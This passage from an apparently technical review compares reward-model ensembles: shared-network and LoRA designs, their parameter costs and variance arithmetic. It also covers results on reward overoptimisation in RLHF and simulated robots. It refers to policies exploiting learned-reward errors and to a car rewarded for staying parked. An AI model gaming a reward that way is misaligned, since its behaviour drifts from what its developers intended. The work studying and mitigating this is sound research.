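A full ensemble of large reward models needs a lot of memory. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used reward models with 7 billion parameters. Three separate copies have 21 billion parameters, which take up about 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The researchers could use the full ensemble to select among finished answers but could not run it during PPO.

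They tried two cheaper designs. In one, the members share the whole network except for the final layer, which turns the network's output into a score. In the other, each member also has a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that slightly changes the shared network. If M is the size of the main network, L the size of a final layer and A the size of an adapter, the totals for k members are:

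| Design | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) |
| Shared network, separate final layers | M + kL |
| Shared network, separate final layers and adapters | M + kL + kA |

On a test of multi-turn conversation, policies trained with the adapter version scored 4.35 and those trained with only separate final layers scored 4.20. Each score had an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the difference is small. Both versions used the mean, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation made little difference.

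In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that a shared network with three final layers did about as well as three separate models. The shared network needed one pass through the training data, while they trained each separate model for three. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes averaging the parameters of several reward models into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one of those models.

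Sharing a network probably makes averaging less effective, because the members' errors become more correlated. By the variance formula, if sharing raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8, averaging three members removes 13 per cent of the variance instead of 33 per cent. The most diverse ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues tested also took the most compute, because each member needed its own pretraining.

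### Ensembles for simulated robots

Reward models for simulated robots are small, so adding more of them to an ensemble takes much less computation. Metz and colleagues report only a modest increase in training time, though memory use can grow considerably. They averaged six reward models, one for each kind of feedback in their study. All six estimate the same true reward, so this is an ensemble in the strict sense.

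For the running robot HalfCheetah, the ensemble matched the best single type of feedback. For the two-legged Walker2d, it did no better than the average for a single type, and sometimes worse. Metz and colleagues also tried giving less weight to models whose predictions were less certain, but this version had failures too. In preliminary tests, combining only some of the feedback types worked better than combining all six.

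One possible reason is that the members differ in quality. Suppose one member's error has a variance of 1, the other five have variances of 9, and all the errors are independent. The variance of the mean error is (1 + 5 × 9)/36 = 1.28, which is higher than the good member's variance of 1.

### Which failures an ensemble can address

An ensemble mainly addresses one of the three ways a hand-built reward can fail, the wrong optimum, and does so only partly. It helps when a designer has replaced the hand-written terms with a learned reward whose errors differ from one training run to the next. It doesn't correct errors that all the members share, such as those caused by the instructions to raters or by video clips that don't show motor torque.

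Averaging copies of a hand-written function has no effect, because every copy has the same errors. An ensemble would need functions written independently by several designers, and even their errors may be correlated. Most of the Hungry Thirsty experts, for example, made the same kind of mistake when they scored states, so an average of their rewards would probably keep some of that error.

If the reward is right but training stops at a poor policy, a more accurate estimate of the same reward is unlikely to help. If a half-trained self-driving car gets more reward by staying parked than by driving, averaging five models that give the same reward won't change that. Averaging might make the reward change more smoothly when designers retrain it during a run, but Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed and left that question to future work.

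An ensemble also doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to find good weights for different goals. Five accurate models of passenger comfort don't determine how much comfort is worth compared with an earlier arrival. The penalised mean adds another setting, λ, though Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked well.
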